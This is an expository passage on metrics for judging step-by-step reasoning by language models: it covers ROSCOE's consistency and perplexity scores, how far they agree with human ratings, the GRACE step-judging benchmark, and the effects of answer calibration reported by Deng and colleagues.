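Step consistency is hard to interpret as the share of rationales without contradictions. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Deng and colleagues report a step consistency of 7.77 for few-shot prompting before calibration, although 97.67 percent of the answers were right. That score means the highest contradiction probability in each rationale averaged 0.92. It seems very unlikely that nearly all of these rationales contradicted themselves, even though a right answer can follow from contradictory text.

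Changing quantities can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K solutions contain them too, and few-shot rationales for GSM8K scored 97.94 on the same measure. Golovneva and colleagues print one solution that begins with 36 sodas and ends with 11. The difference may come from the phrasing of the few-shot examples, or from how the program split the text into steps. A rationale that reaches the classifier as a single step has no pairs of steps, so it would get a perfect score if the program treats the missing maximum as 0. Checking these possibilities would require the released rationales and code.

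### Consistent but invalid reasoning

A high consistency score means that the classifier found no likely contradiction between two sentences, but a step can score high without following from the ones before it. Golovneva and colleagues say the score measures "logical entailment errors", but the formula ignores the probability of entailment. A pair with probabilities of 0.90 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction has a consistency of 0.95. So does a pair with 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, even though its later step probably doesn't follow from the earlier one. A list of unrelated true statements could therefore have a step consistency close to 1.

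The score suits contradictions that are clear from two sentences alone. In an example from the taxonomy of Golovneva and colleagues, a model's explanation first places all the graphite inside a nuclear reactor and then places some of it outside.

Other contradictions appear only when a reader combines several sentences. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues give an example in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. A question-answering model answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. Any two of these answers are logically compatible, but all three together are not. The lucky path has the same structure. Its claims are that the sisters had 64 chocolates, that they ate 35 and that 39 remain. Any two of these claims could be true together, so a check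 that compares only pairs has no contradiction to find.

Step consistency also never compares a step with itself. The slip path's error, 74 − 35 = 49, lies within one step. An NLI model might detect it when comparing that step with another, but the formula doesn't test whether a single equation is true. Source consistency is somewhat more likely to catch the lucky path's error, because the problem gives 32 and 42 in one sentence and the path gives 64 as their sum, but the classifier would have to add the numbers to detect the conflict.

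### Other meanings of consistency

ROSCOE calls step consistency "Self-Consistency", but the score is unrelated to self-consistency voting. It compares the steps within one reasoning path, so it doesn't depend on whether other samples reach the same answer. Ten rationales can agree on an answer even though each contradicts itself. Deng and colleagues avoid the name clash by labelling the score "Consistency (Within Steps)".

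The same contradiction probability can also be used to compare samples. According to its documentation, CVS Health's software component *uqlm.black box.nli.NLIScorer* uses an NLI model to compute confidence scores from a response and other sampled responses. These scores measure agreement between whole outputs, so they would not replace a check within one rationale.

Consistency can also refer to how a model answers related questions. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, define compositional consistency through substitution. They ask a model for the value of (2 × 3) + (6/2) and separately for the value of 2 × 3. If the model answers 6 to the second question, they replace 2 × 3 with 6 in the first and ask for the total again. The model is compositionally consistent if it answers the part correctly and gives the same total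 for both versions of the whole question.

They ran this test on 400 random arithmetic expressions, with numbers up to 999 and brackets nested up to five deep. The best models they tested, including the 2023 version of GPT-4, were consistent less than half of the time. On a second task, translating questions about US geography into a formal query language, the best consistency rates were below 65 percent. In 90 percent of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model had answered the part correctly, but its final answer changed when that part was replaced with its value.

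Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction still applies. Chen and colleagues' test checks whether a model's answers to the parts of a problem fit its answer to the whole, which requires asking the model new questions. Step consistency uses only the finished text. A model could write a rationale without contradictions and still give a different total when someone replaces an intermediate expression with its value.

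### From token probabilities to a perplexity score

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text with n tokens t₁, …, tₙ, perplexity is

PPL = exp[−(1/n) Σₖ ln p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)], summed over k = 1, …, n.

Perplexity has a minimum of 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of k corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

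Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens.

ROSCOE inverts perplexity to put it on the same scale as its other metrics. The perplexity score of the four-token text is 1/2.83 = 0.354, or 35.4 on the percentage scale that Deng and colleagues use. This score equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the n-th root of their product.

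| Rationales from Deng and colleagues | Perplexity score | Corresponding perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, few-shot, before calibration | 9.14 | 10.9 |
| GSM8K, few-shot, after self-verification | 14.90 | 6.7 |
| CSQA, few-shot, before calibration | 2.46 | 40.7 |

The wording of the results is confusing because a higher score means lower perplexity. When Deng and colleagues write that calibration "weakens" perplexity, they mean that the score falls, so perplexity itself rises and the text becomes less predictable to GPT-2. Equal differences in the score can also mean very different changes in perplexity. Raising the score from 2 to 3 lowers perplexity from 50 to 33.3, while raising it from 14 to 15 lowers perplexity from 7.1 to 6.7.

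Averaging the scores of many rationales gives more weight to very predictable ones, because the scores are inverted perplexities. For example, two rationales with perplexities of 4 and 20 have scores of 25 and 5. Their mean score of 15 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.7, but their mean perplexity is 12. The perplexities in the table above are converted from the reported scores, so they may differ from the average perplexity of the rationales.

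### Predictable to which model?

In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales and GPT-2 Large supplied the probabilities, so the perplexity score measures how well GPT-2 Large predicts the text, not how confident GPT-3.5 was in it. If GPT-3.5 gave the token "39" a probability of 0.99 when it wrote the last step of a Leah solution, and GPT-2 Large gave the same token 0.02, only the 0.02 would enter the score. In contrast, the probabilities used to weight votes or choose among reasoning paths come from the model that wrote the paths.

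Some researchers use the same model to write and score a text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) calls the result self-perplexity and warns against comparing its absolute values across models. Scoring all texts with one fixed model, as ROSCOE does, puts them on a common scale, but the scores then reflect that model's biases. ROSCOE uses GPT-2 Large without further training.

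ROSCOE also computes the perplexity score from the rationale h alone, so GPT-2 predicts each token using only the earlier tokens of the rationale. The name "Leah" and the number 32 would be easy to predict from the problem, but GPT-2 is not given the problem. For the same reason, the score does not fall simply because a rationale answers the wrong question. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of "A dog is sleeping on the sofa", which can have low perplexity as a reconstruction of a sentence about the weather because it is fluent.

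*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) measured perplexity with a smaller version of GPT-2 and found that it was lower for ChatGPT's texts than for human ones, both for whole texts and for single sentences. If this also holds for solutions to reasoning problems, a teacher's careful solution could score worse on perplexity than ChatGPT's simply because people vary their wording more.

### Chain and step versions

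ROSCOE has two perplexity scores, which differ in the context that GPT-2 receives. Perplexity-Chain joins the steps with spaces and treats them as one text, so each token's context includes all earlier steps. Perplexity-Step scores each step without the others and inverts the average of their perplexities:

Perplexity-Chain = 1 / PPL(h)

Perplexity-Step = 1 / [(1/N) Σᵢ PPL(hᵢ)].

Suppose three steps of equal length have perplexities of 10, 20 and 30 when GPT-2 scores them separately. Their mean is 20, so Perplexity-Step is 1/20, or 0.05. When GPT-2 scores the steps as one chain, the second and third become easier to predict because names and phrases recur. If the three perplexities are then 10, 8 and 6, their geometric mean is 7.8 and Perplexity-Chain is 1/7.8, or 0.128.

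Perplexity-Step gives each step the same weight, however few tokens it contains. If the third step is just a number with a perplexity of 500, the mean of 10, 20 and 500 is 177 and the score drops below 0.006. In Perplexity-Chain, that step would count only in proportion to its number of tokens.

Deng and colleagues use the chain version and describe it as an indicator of language coherence. It suits that purpose better than Perplexity-Step, which stays the same when the steps are reordered. But a text can be predictable from one phrase to the next without forming a coherent argument. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* reports that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information, not whether it captures long-range dependencies. That study concerns very long inputs, whereas a rationale has only a few sentences, so it gives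 only limited reason to doubt the chain score.

### Repetition, length and numbers

Perplexity varies with several features that have little to do with the quality of reasoning. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested three and found that short texts were more likely to have high perplexity than long ones, that repeated passages lowered it, and that punctuation marks could change it considerably. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) also warns about length and repetition, and concludes that perplexity is unreliable as the only indicator of text quality.

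Repetition lowers perplexity because a model can predict the second copy of a passage from the first. Suppose GPT-2 gives the tokens of a rationale a geometric mean probability of 0.10, which is a score of 10. If the rationale then repeats itself word for word, and the tokens of the copy have a geometric mean probability of 0.90, the geometric mean for the whole text rises to 0.30 and the score triples to 30 without any new reasoning. ROSCOE has metrics for repetition, but Deng and colleagues did not include them, and none of their other text scores is designed to penalise repetition.

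Length probably matters for a related reason. The first tokens of a text have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text. A longer rationale therefore tends to have a higher perplexity score, but additional steps can only lower its step consistency or leave it unchanged. A method that selects longer rationales could raise one score and lower the other through length alone. *Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points to evidence that perplexity can be unreliable when the input is long and irrelevant.

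Arithmetic poses a particular problem. The correct continuation of "32 + 42 =" is 74, but GPT-2 was not built as a calculator and may give 74 little more probability than other two-digit numbers. Suppose it gives 39 a probability of 0.020 and 49 a probability of 0.015 at the end of a 40-token rationale. If all the other tokens are the same and the score with 39 is 10.00, the score with 49 is 9.93. A correct answer and a wrong one would get almost the same score, and a slight change in wording could easily reverse their order.

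In an experiment that fits this expectation, Golovneva and colleagues inserted up to three errors into solutions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Their language-coherence metrics, which include perplexity, hardly changed with the number of errors. The researchers suggest that changes such as shuffled numbers or a randomly replaced operation are harder to detect with metrics based on language models.

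Format can affect perplexity more than a wrong digit does. Some GSM8K solutions contain the same calculation twice, once in the sentence and once between special brackets for a calculator. GPT-2 may predict the brackets poorly and the second copy well. Few-shot prompting also produces fixed phrases such as "The answer is", which become predictable after their first words. Differences between few-shot and zero-shot perplexity scores therefore partly reflect format.

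### Low perplexity and good text

Perplexity is useful for finding garbled text, which contains improbable sequences of tokens and usually has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. But GPT-3.5 rarely writes garbled sentences, so differences in perplexity among its rationales are more likely to come from vocabulary, numbers, length and layout.

Word choice alone can strongly affect perplexity. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermark that pushes a text generator away from its most probable tokens. In 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B, the watermark raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58, as measured by a different model, Gemma 4 31B. The paper reports perplexity only because this is customary in the field and relies on other measures of quality.

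Searching for the most probable text can produce worse text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Holtzman and colleagues, who compared two ways of generating text. Beam search looks for a sequence with high overall probability, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling produced better text, although that text had a lower likelihood. Choosing rationales for a high perplexity score could therefore favour bland or repetitive ones.

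Low perplexity does not indicate factual accuracy either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about individual training records. The private models often wrote text with lower average perplexity, but the non-private model had higher average FactScores, which measure factual accuracy. Across the generated science texts, perplexity did not predict accuracy.

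Part of the reason is that perplexity averages over tokens, while a single token can make an argument wrong. If one of the 0.5 probabilities in the four-token example drops to 0.001, the score falls from 35.4 to 7.5. In a text of 100 tokens with the same starting score, that change lowers it only to 33.2. A wrong number in a long rationale can therefore have little effect on the score even when GPT-2 gives that number a very low probability.

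Veličković and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple task in which a model copies a string of zeros and ones. Under certain assumptions about the model's design, they show that if it copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with high confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though their perplexity is almost as low. They also compared strings of zeros to the same strings with a 1 at the end, using a small model trained for copying and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. As the strings grew longer, the perplexities of the two kinds moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier but followed the same trend.

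Their proof concerns how well perplexity reveals a model's own mistakes, whereas ROSCOE's perplexity score uses one model to assess another model's text. Both average in the same way. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* criticises the use of a fixed model such as GPT-2 Large to score generated text. It argues that such scores measure only how predictable the text is to the scoring model, not whether it is grammatical or coherent in meaning, and that a vast number of predictable texts are still of low quality.

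## Do these scores agree with human judgements of reasoning?

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE's metrics in two ways. They inserted errors into correct solutions and measured how well the metrics separated the altered solutions from the originals. They also had people mark the errors in rationales written by language models. The metrics did very well in the first test and much less well in the second. On GSM8K, only one of the five text scores that Deng and colleagues use was clearly higher for the rationales people rated better, and the perplexity score was higher for those they rated worse.

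### The two tests

The test with inserted errors used six datasets that come with step-by-step solutions, including MATH and EntailmentBank. A program altered half of the solutions using one of 12 rules. Eight of the rules work on any text. They repeat, remove, swap, shuffle or negate steps, insert a step from another solution, replace a name or damage the grammar. The other four change the numbers or operations in arithmetic. Because the program makes every change, nobody has to judge which solutions contain an error.

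The human ratings came from five expert annotators, who read 965 rationales from five datasets. The 200 rationales for GSM8K came from an existing set of solutions by a 175-billion-parameter model, and GPT-3 wrote the others. The annotators rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence, and marked the types of error in each step, which took about two and a half minutes per rationale. Golovneva and colleagues had also tried anonymous crowd workers, but found it hard to get accurate annotations from them even at average rates above 30 dollars an hour.

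### Somers' D

Both tests measure agreement with Somers' D, which shows how often a metric puts two rationales in the right order. For one type of error, it considers every pair made up of a rationale with the error and a rationale without it:

D = (pairs where the error-free rationale scores higher − pairs where it scores lower) / all such pairs.

Suppose a metric gives three error-free rationales the scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and two rationales with a missing step the scores 0.80 and 0.60. The error-free rationale scores higher in five of the six possible pairs and lower in one (0.70 against 0.80), so D = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

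D is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if the metric does no better than chance, and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (D + 1)/2, so a D of 0.40 means 70 percent. For the ratings from 1 to 5, D covers all pairs with different ratings, and a pair is in the right order if the better-rated rationale also has the higher score.

A positive D means that higher scores go with fewer errors, even though Golovneva and colleagues define D with a variable that indicates the presence of an error. In their appendix, they explain that D is 1 when every rationale scoring above some threshold is free of the error and every rationale below it has the error.

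### High agreement on inserted errors

The table gives the main results by metric family. The middle column shows the lowest and highest values among the six datasets with inserted errors, using ROSCOE's own fine-tuned embeddings.

| Family | D for inserted errors | D for human judgements, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | 0.763 to 1.000 | 0.392 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.624 to 1.000 | 0.514 |
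| Logical inference | 0.289 to 0.917 | 0.345 |
| Language coherence | 0.359 to 0.859 | −0.184 |

Each of these values is the highest statistically significant D that any metric in the family reached on any type of error, so it can, and often does, come from a metric that Deng and colleagues never used. Metrics for repeated steps produced the 0.392 and the 0.514 on GSM8K, as well as the alignment family's results on four of the six datasets with inserted errors. A program can easily find an exact copy of a step, which explains the perfect 1.000 on EQASC.

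The embedding model also had an advantage in the first test. Golovneva and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the altered datasets and tested the metrics on the test portions, so its training covered all 12 kinds of alteration, on problems of the same type.

This training made a large difference to informativeness. On MATH with the fine-tuned embeddings, D for Info-Chain was 0.216 for removed steps but above 0.5 for each of the ten other rules applied there, reaching 0.777 for negated steps. With all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose embedding model, D for negated steps fell to 0.063, and only inserted steps from other solutions gave a value above 0.2. Faithfulness changed similarly, with D for a randomly replaced number falling from 0.376 with the fine-tuned embeddings to 0.060 with the general-purpose ones.

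The perplexity score does not use embeddings, but it had a different problem with repeated steps. On all five datasets where the program inserted them as errors, solutions with a repeated step tended to score higher than those without one, with D between −0.165 and −0.690. This fits the known effect of repetition on perplexity.

### The five scores on GSM8K

The table below shows the results for each of Deng and colleagues' five text scores, taken from the same paper's appendix. Scores that need embeddings use the fine-tuned ones. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 200 GSM8K rationales have each error. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

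| Text score | Overall quality | Missing step (81) | Faulty logic (57) | Factual error (56) | Redundancy (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.012 | 0.027 | −0.024 | 0.014 | −0.019 |
| Informativeness | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.385* |
| Step consistency | 0.283* | 0.223* | 0.219* | 0.345* | 0.354 |
| Source consistency | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.172* | 0.030 |
| Perplexity score | −0.332* | −0.408* | −0.354* | −0.273* | −0.682* |

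Faithfulness had no significant relation to any of the annotators' judgements on this dataset. A D of 0.012 for overall quality means the better rationale had the higher faithfulness score in about 51 percent of pairs. Informativeness did better only for redundancy, which annotators found in just 13 rationales.

ROUGE-L, a 2004 measure that only counts words shared in the same order, was more closely related to quality than either of these scores. It reached 0.176 for overall quality and 0.252 for missing steps when comparing each rationale with its problem statement. Golovneva and colleagues report that ROSCOE outperforms such older measures on every human-judged dataset, but on GSM8K this is true of the best metric in the suite, not of faithfulness or informativeness.

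Step consistency has the best results. The better of two rationales had the higher score in about 64 percent of pairs, which is useful for comparing large groups but too unreliable for choosing a single rationale. Source consistency has one significant value, a modest 0.172 for factual errors, which could be due to chance. The researchers compared each of these five scores with 11 kinds of judgement at a significance level of 5 percent, so two or three of the 55 comparisons would be significant by chance alone.

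The family maximum of −0.184 comes from the grammar metric and makes perplexity look better than it was, since the perplexity score's least negative significant result is −0.273. In about 70 percent of pairs, the rationale with a missing step was more predictable to GPT-2 than the complete one. Repetition may explain the very low value for redundancy. For missing steps, a more likely reason is that complete solutions contain more numbers and equations, which GPT-2 predicts poorly. A fall in the perplexity score on GSM8K is not a sign of worse reasoning, and these ratings would suggest better reasoning.

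The errors in real rationales also differed from the inserted ones. Four of the 12 rules damage arithmetic, but annotators found arithmetic errors in only seven of the 200 GSM8K rationales. Missing steps were the most common error in all five human-judged datasets. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics that need no reference solution don't consistently detect removed steps across datasets. A metric can therefore do well on average over the 12 rules and still fail to detect the most common error in real rationales.

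### Other datasets

The relation between the scores and human ratings varies by dataset. The next table compares D for overall quality across GSM8K and three other datasets. DROP's questions about passages often require counting or sorting, e-SNLI's task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and CosmosQA tests common sense about everyday stories.

| Text score | GSM8K | DROP | e-SNLI | CosmosQA |
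|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Step consistency | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Source consistency | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity score | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Step consistency, the most useful score on GSM8K, has almost no relation to quality on the other three datasets, and the negative relation for perplexity also disappears there. Faithfulness reaches 0.24 on e-SNLI, where the explanation has to stay close to two given sentences, so grounding may matter more there than in arithmetic. No score is above 0.11 on more than two of the four datasets. People did not rate explanations for CSQA, the commonsense dataset in Deng and colleagues' experiments, and the differences between the rated datasets give little basis for predicting how the scores would behave on it.

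### From ROSCOE's tests to the calibration results

Deng and colleagues calculated faithfulness and informativeness with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is not one of the three embedding models tested in ROSCOE. The closest of the three is probably all-mpnet-base-v2, which is also a general-purpose model for comparing sentences. With that model on GSM8K, D for overall quality was −0.039 for faithfulness and 0.059 for informativeness, and D for informativeness and redundancy fell from 0.385 to 0.128. The smaller model might do better or worse, but ROSCOE's tests don't show that either score agrees with human judgement when calculated with this kind of embedding. The consistency and perplexity scores do not depend on the embedding model.

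The range of a score also varies between datasets, so the Info-Chain cut-off that worked on EntailmentBank failed on EQASC. Golovneva and colleagues found the same variation in older metrics and concluded that anyone using such scores to classify rationales must first adjust for differences in mean and spread.

Comparing scores before and after answer calibration avoids much of this difficulty, because the problems stay the same. But calibration chooses among several rationales for one problem, as with the sound path and the lucky path in the Leah example, and the human ratings do not test whether the scores can tell such rationales apart. Somers' D mostly compares rationales for different problems. Harder problems may lead to longer rationales with more errors, so a score that depends on length could agree with the annotators without being able to tell good reasoning from bad. To test whether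 the scores can compare rationales for one problem, annotators would have to rate several answers to the same question.

If Deng and colleagues used model solutions as the source, their faithfulness score would be ROSCOE's Reasoning Alignment. With the fine-tuned embeddings, that metric reached a D of 1.000 for some inserted error on every dataset, but the intact half of the solutions were also the references. Each was compared with an identical text and got a perfect score, so almost any change to a step lowered the score. ROUGE-L also reached 1.000 on all six datasets. Reasoning Alignment still could not detect a repeated step (0.011 on MATH) or a removed one (0.019), because every remaining step had an exact match in the reference. A correct rationale from a language model would rarely match the reference word for word, so these results are weak evidence of how the metric would perform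 on real rationales.

Small differences in the embedding-based scores also call for caution. Golovneva and colleagues fixed the random seed because the scores otherwise varied by about 0.01, or one point on the percentage scale that Deng and colleagues use. A one-point difference for a single rationale could therefore be noise. Averaging over hundreds of rationales cancels out most of this variation if it is independent from one rationale to the next.

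### Language models as judges of steps

More recent work often has a language model read the rationale and judge each step. For example, *LlamaV-o1* (2025), which concerns step-by-step reasoning about images, prompts a model to give ratings under names from ROSCOE, such as faithfulness and informativeness. The model does not compute cosines and average them over steps as ROSCOE does, so its ratings are not comparable with those of Deng and colleagues, and ROSCOE's tests against human judgement do not apply to them.

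*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a collection of rationales with human labels for every step, built to measure how well model judges work. A step counts as faithful if each of its claims is supported by the given text or follows validly from it. This is a form of grounding faithfulness, which the paper distinguishes from causal faithfulness. The definition is more lenient than a cosine in accepting a valid deduction that shares few words with the source, and stricter in rejecting a near-copy with one wrong fact. Outside knowledge counts as unfaithful, so a step that named Seattle in the fish-market example would fail unless the text mentioned the city.

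The questions come from four datasets. Two require a model to link facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two consist of logic questions from exams. Ten models produced 160,000 rationales with more than 640,000 steps. To classify the errors, Pham and colleagues had a model describe the faults in a sample, grouped more than 30,000 descriptions by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight categories. The categories include unsupported claims, contradictions of the text, and conclusions that go further than the premises allow.

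Three language models then labelled every step, and all three agreed on whether a step was faithful in 79.2 percent of cases. Pham and colleagues drew the training set mainly from the rationales on which the models agreed, and the test set from those on which they disagreed. Four people, working in two pairs, labelled the test set's 437 rationales, which contain 2,044 steps. Both members of a pair labelled each step independently, and a fifth annotator settled their disagreements. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can therefore apply this definition fairly reliably, even to cases on which the models disagree.

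The next table shows how well some of the automatic judges matched the human labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100.

| Judge | F1, faithful or unfaithful | F1, type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

The best judges find most of the faulty steps but are worse at explaining what is wrong with them. These figures come from deliberately difficult cases, so the same judges would probably do better on ordinary rationales. Two Qwen3.5 models were among those whose disagreements determined the test set, which may have especially lowered their own scores of about 75.

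The judge's instructions also affect its score. When Pham and colleagues left out the list of error types, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8. When they had it judge one step at a time, without seeing the later steps, its score fell to 67.3, although Qwen3.5-27B's rose by one point under the same change. Reports of model-judged faithfulness therefore need to name the model and describe the prompt, just as reports of alignment scores need to name the embedding model.

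F1 and Somers' D measure different things, and the main results of GRACE compare only language models with each other, so we cannot tell from them how much better a model judge would be than ROSCOE's formulas on the same steps. The datasets also exclude complex arithmetic. Researchers had already developed step-level checkers for mathematics, since a calculation has a definite right answer, but Pham and colleagues note that checkers trained on mathematics struggle with errors of meaning in ordinary text.

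They found that 49.5 percent of the test rationales with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer (47.3 percent for the logic questions and 51.6 percent for the Wikipedia questions). Reaching the correct answer despite faulty reasoning, as in the Leah example, is thus common, at least in this set. Because the set contains only rationales on which the model judges disagreed, 49.5 percent is not an estimate for rationales in general.

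A training experiment in the same paper suggests that accuracy and faithfulness can also move in opposite directions. Pham and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards only for correct answers. Its answers improved on both kinds of question, but the share of steps that a Qwen judge rated faithful fell from 67.7 to 63.6 percent. When they added a reward for faithful steps, that share rose to 74.6 percent and the answers improved a little further. With rewards only for correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter model also lost some faithfulness, but a 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly, so the conflict is not inevitable. Part of the gain from the added reward may reflect preferences shared by the Qwen and Gemma models, because the reward model was trained on labels that a group of these models agreed on, and the judges came from the same two families. Human ratings of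 the new rationales could check this.

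## What happened to the scores when answers were calibrated?

Deng and colleagues generated reasoning paths with GPT-3.5-turbo in June 2023, then applied self-consistency voting and self-verification to them and scored the rationales that remained. On average, voting raised accuracy and left faithfulness and informativeness almost unchanged. Self-verification raised accuracy somewhat less and lowered both faithfulness and informativeness by about half a point.

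### The experiment

The experiment used five datasets. Four contain arithmetic problems: GSM8K, MultiArith, SVAMP (short word problems, varied to catch models that rely on surface cues) and MathQA (harder multiple-choice problems). The fifth, CSQA, tests common sense. The researchers gave the model few-shot and zero-shot prompts on each dataset, which makes ten settings. For the few-shot prompts they used complexity-based prompting, which favours worked examples with many steps.

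In every setting the model produced ten paths per question at a temperature of 0.7. Each of the 20 comparisons is between a single uncalibrated path and the result of voting or self-verification over the ten. Deng and colleagues don't say how they obtained the single path. If it came from greedy decoding, a change in the text scores could be due partly to sampling and not only to selection.

The researchers generated the paths between 8 and 23 June 2023 and calibrated the answers between 12 October and 8 November. The gap doesn't affect voting, which only counts existing answers. But self-verification needs new output from the model, and OpenAI sometimes updated the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo", so the version that checked the paths may not be the one that generated them.

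The first version of the paper, from November 2023, also explains why M, the maximum number of steps, is 10 on CSQA and 3 elsewhere. On CSQA, Deng and colleagues followed the original self-verification method and ran a one-step check ten times, so M was the number of runs there, not the number of steps in the rationale. This explanation, which the published version omits, suggests that at least on CSQA, self-verification repeatedly tested a candidate as a whole and did not count the correct steps of its rationale.

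### Changes across the 20 comparisons

The table gives the results for three of the ten settings. All values are on a scale from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every column.

| Setting and method | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Step consistency | Source consistency | Perplexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, few-shot, single path | 78.20 | 87.73 | 95.74 | 30.57 | 9.82 | 6.65 |
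| Voting | 84.40 | 87.60 | 95.71 | 33.51 | 9.92 | 6.22 |
| Self-verification | 85.80 | 87.26 | 95.00 | 33.39 | 10.41 | 6.23 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot, single path | 62.85 | 86.58 | 95.61 | 97.30 | 93.07 | 15.67 |
| Voting | 71.42 | 86.70 | 95.67 | 97.19 | 94.57 | 14.95 |
| Self-verification | 67.70 | 86.24 | 95.19 | 96.78 | 93.44 | 14.90 |
| CSQA, zero-shot, single path | 67.57 | 79.77 | 95.26 | 25.81 | 29.17 | 9.90 |
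| Voting | 71.58 | 79.51 | 95.21 | 25.08 | 29.69 | 8.96 |
| Self-verification | 66.42 | 79.06 | 94.65 | 25.36 | 28.56 | 9.06 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were both self-verification on CSQA, one with each prompt. In the zero-shot case, shown in the table, self-verification lowered accuracy and all five text scores.

Deng and colleagues report that after answer calibration, faithfulness and informativeness each fell in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the perplexity score fell in 16. On the arithmetic datasets, however, step consistency rose in 10 of 16 comparisons and source consistency rose in 14. On CSQA, step consistency fell in all four comparisons and source consistency fell in three.

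Large and negligible changes count equally in these totals. Faithfulness fell by 2.51 points in one comparison and by 0.06 in three others. One of the 15 falls in informativeness, for voting on zero-shot MathQA, is reported as −0.00. The researchers mark that change and another of −0.05 as "comparable" to the baseline, but the count of 15 includes both. They don't give a rule for what is comparable.

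### Voting and self-verification separately

The counts also combine two methods that had different effects. The next table gives averages, in points, of the paper's published changes, with each of the ten settings weighted equally. The paper does not report these averages.

| Average change | Voting | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +4.76 | +3.71 |
| Faithfulness | −0.04 | −0.56 |
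| Informativeness | 0.00 | −0.65 |
| Step consistency | +0.92 | +6.87 |
| Source consistency | +0.59 | +2.62 |
| Perplexity score | −0.34 | +0.14 |

The falls in faithfulness and informativeness thus came mainly from self-verification, which lowered faithfulness in nine of ten settings and informativeness in all ten. Voting lowered faithfulness in six settings and informativeness in five, about what one would expect if it had no effect. The statement that answer calibration lowers these two scores is therefore too broad, since it applies to only one of the two methods tested.

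On zero-shot MultiArith, voting and self-verification both raised accuracy from 87.00 to 97.00 percent. Voting reduced faithfulness by 0.14 points, while self-verification reduced it by 0.97. Informativeness rose by 0.02 with voting and fell by 0.92 with self-verification. The size of the accuracy gain therefore doesn't determine how much these scores change.

Even self-verification has a small effect. A drop of 0.56 points in faithfulness corresponds to a drop of about 0.011 in the average best cosine between a step and the source. In Deng and colleagues' test of poor prompts on SVAMP, replacing the worked examples with incoherent ones lowered the faithfulness of a single path by 0.97 points and its informativeness by 0.58. With the normal examples, self-verification lowered these scores by 0.47 and 0.74. Its effect is thus comparable to that of using incoherent examples, a change that these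 similarity scores detect poorly.

Voting clearly lowered only one text score, the perplexity score, which fell in nine of ten settings. On few-shot SVAMP it fell from 6.65 to 6.22, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 15.0 to 16.1. A lower score means only that the text was harder for GPT-2 Large to predict. Deng and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the rationales are more complex, which is possible. Human annotators of GSM8K rationales tended to prefer the less predictable ones.

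For self-verification, large changes in the perplexity score partly cancel out in the average. The score rose by 5.76 on few-shot GSM8K and 5.03 on few-shot MultiArith, but fell by 6.25 on zero-shot MathQA. All other changes in this score, with either method, were smaller than one point. A few large changes also distort the consistency averages. For step consistency, the ten changes add up to 68.71 points, of which 66.72 come from few-shot MultiArith and zero-shot MathQA.

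### Rows that may be duplicates

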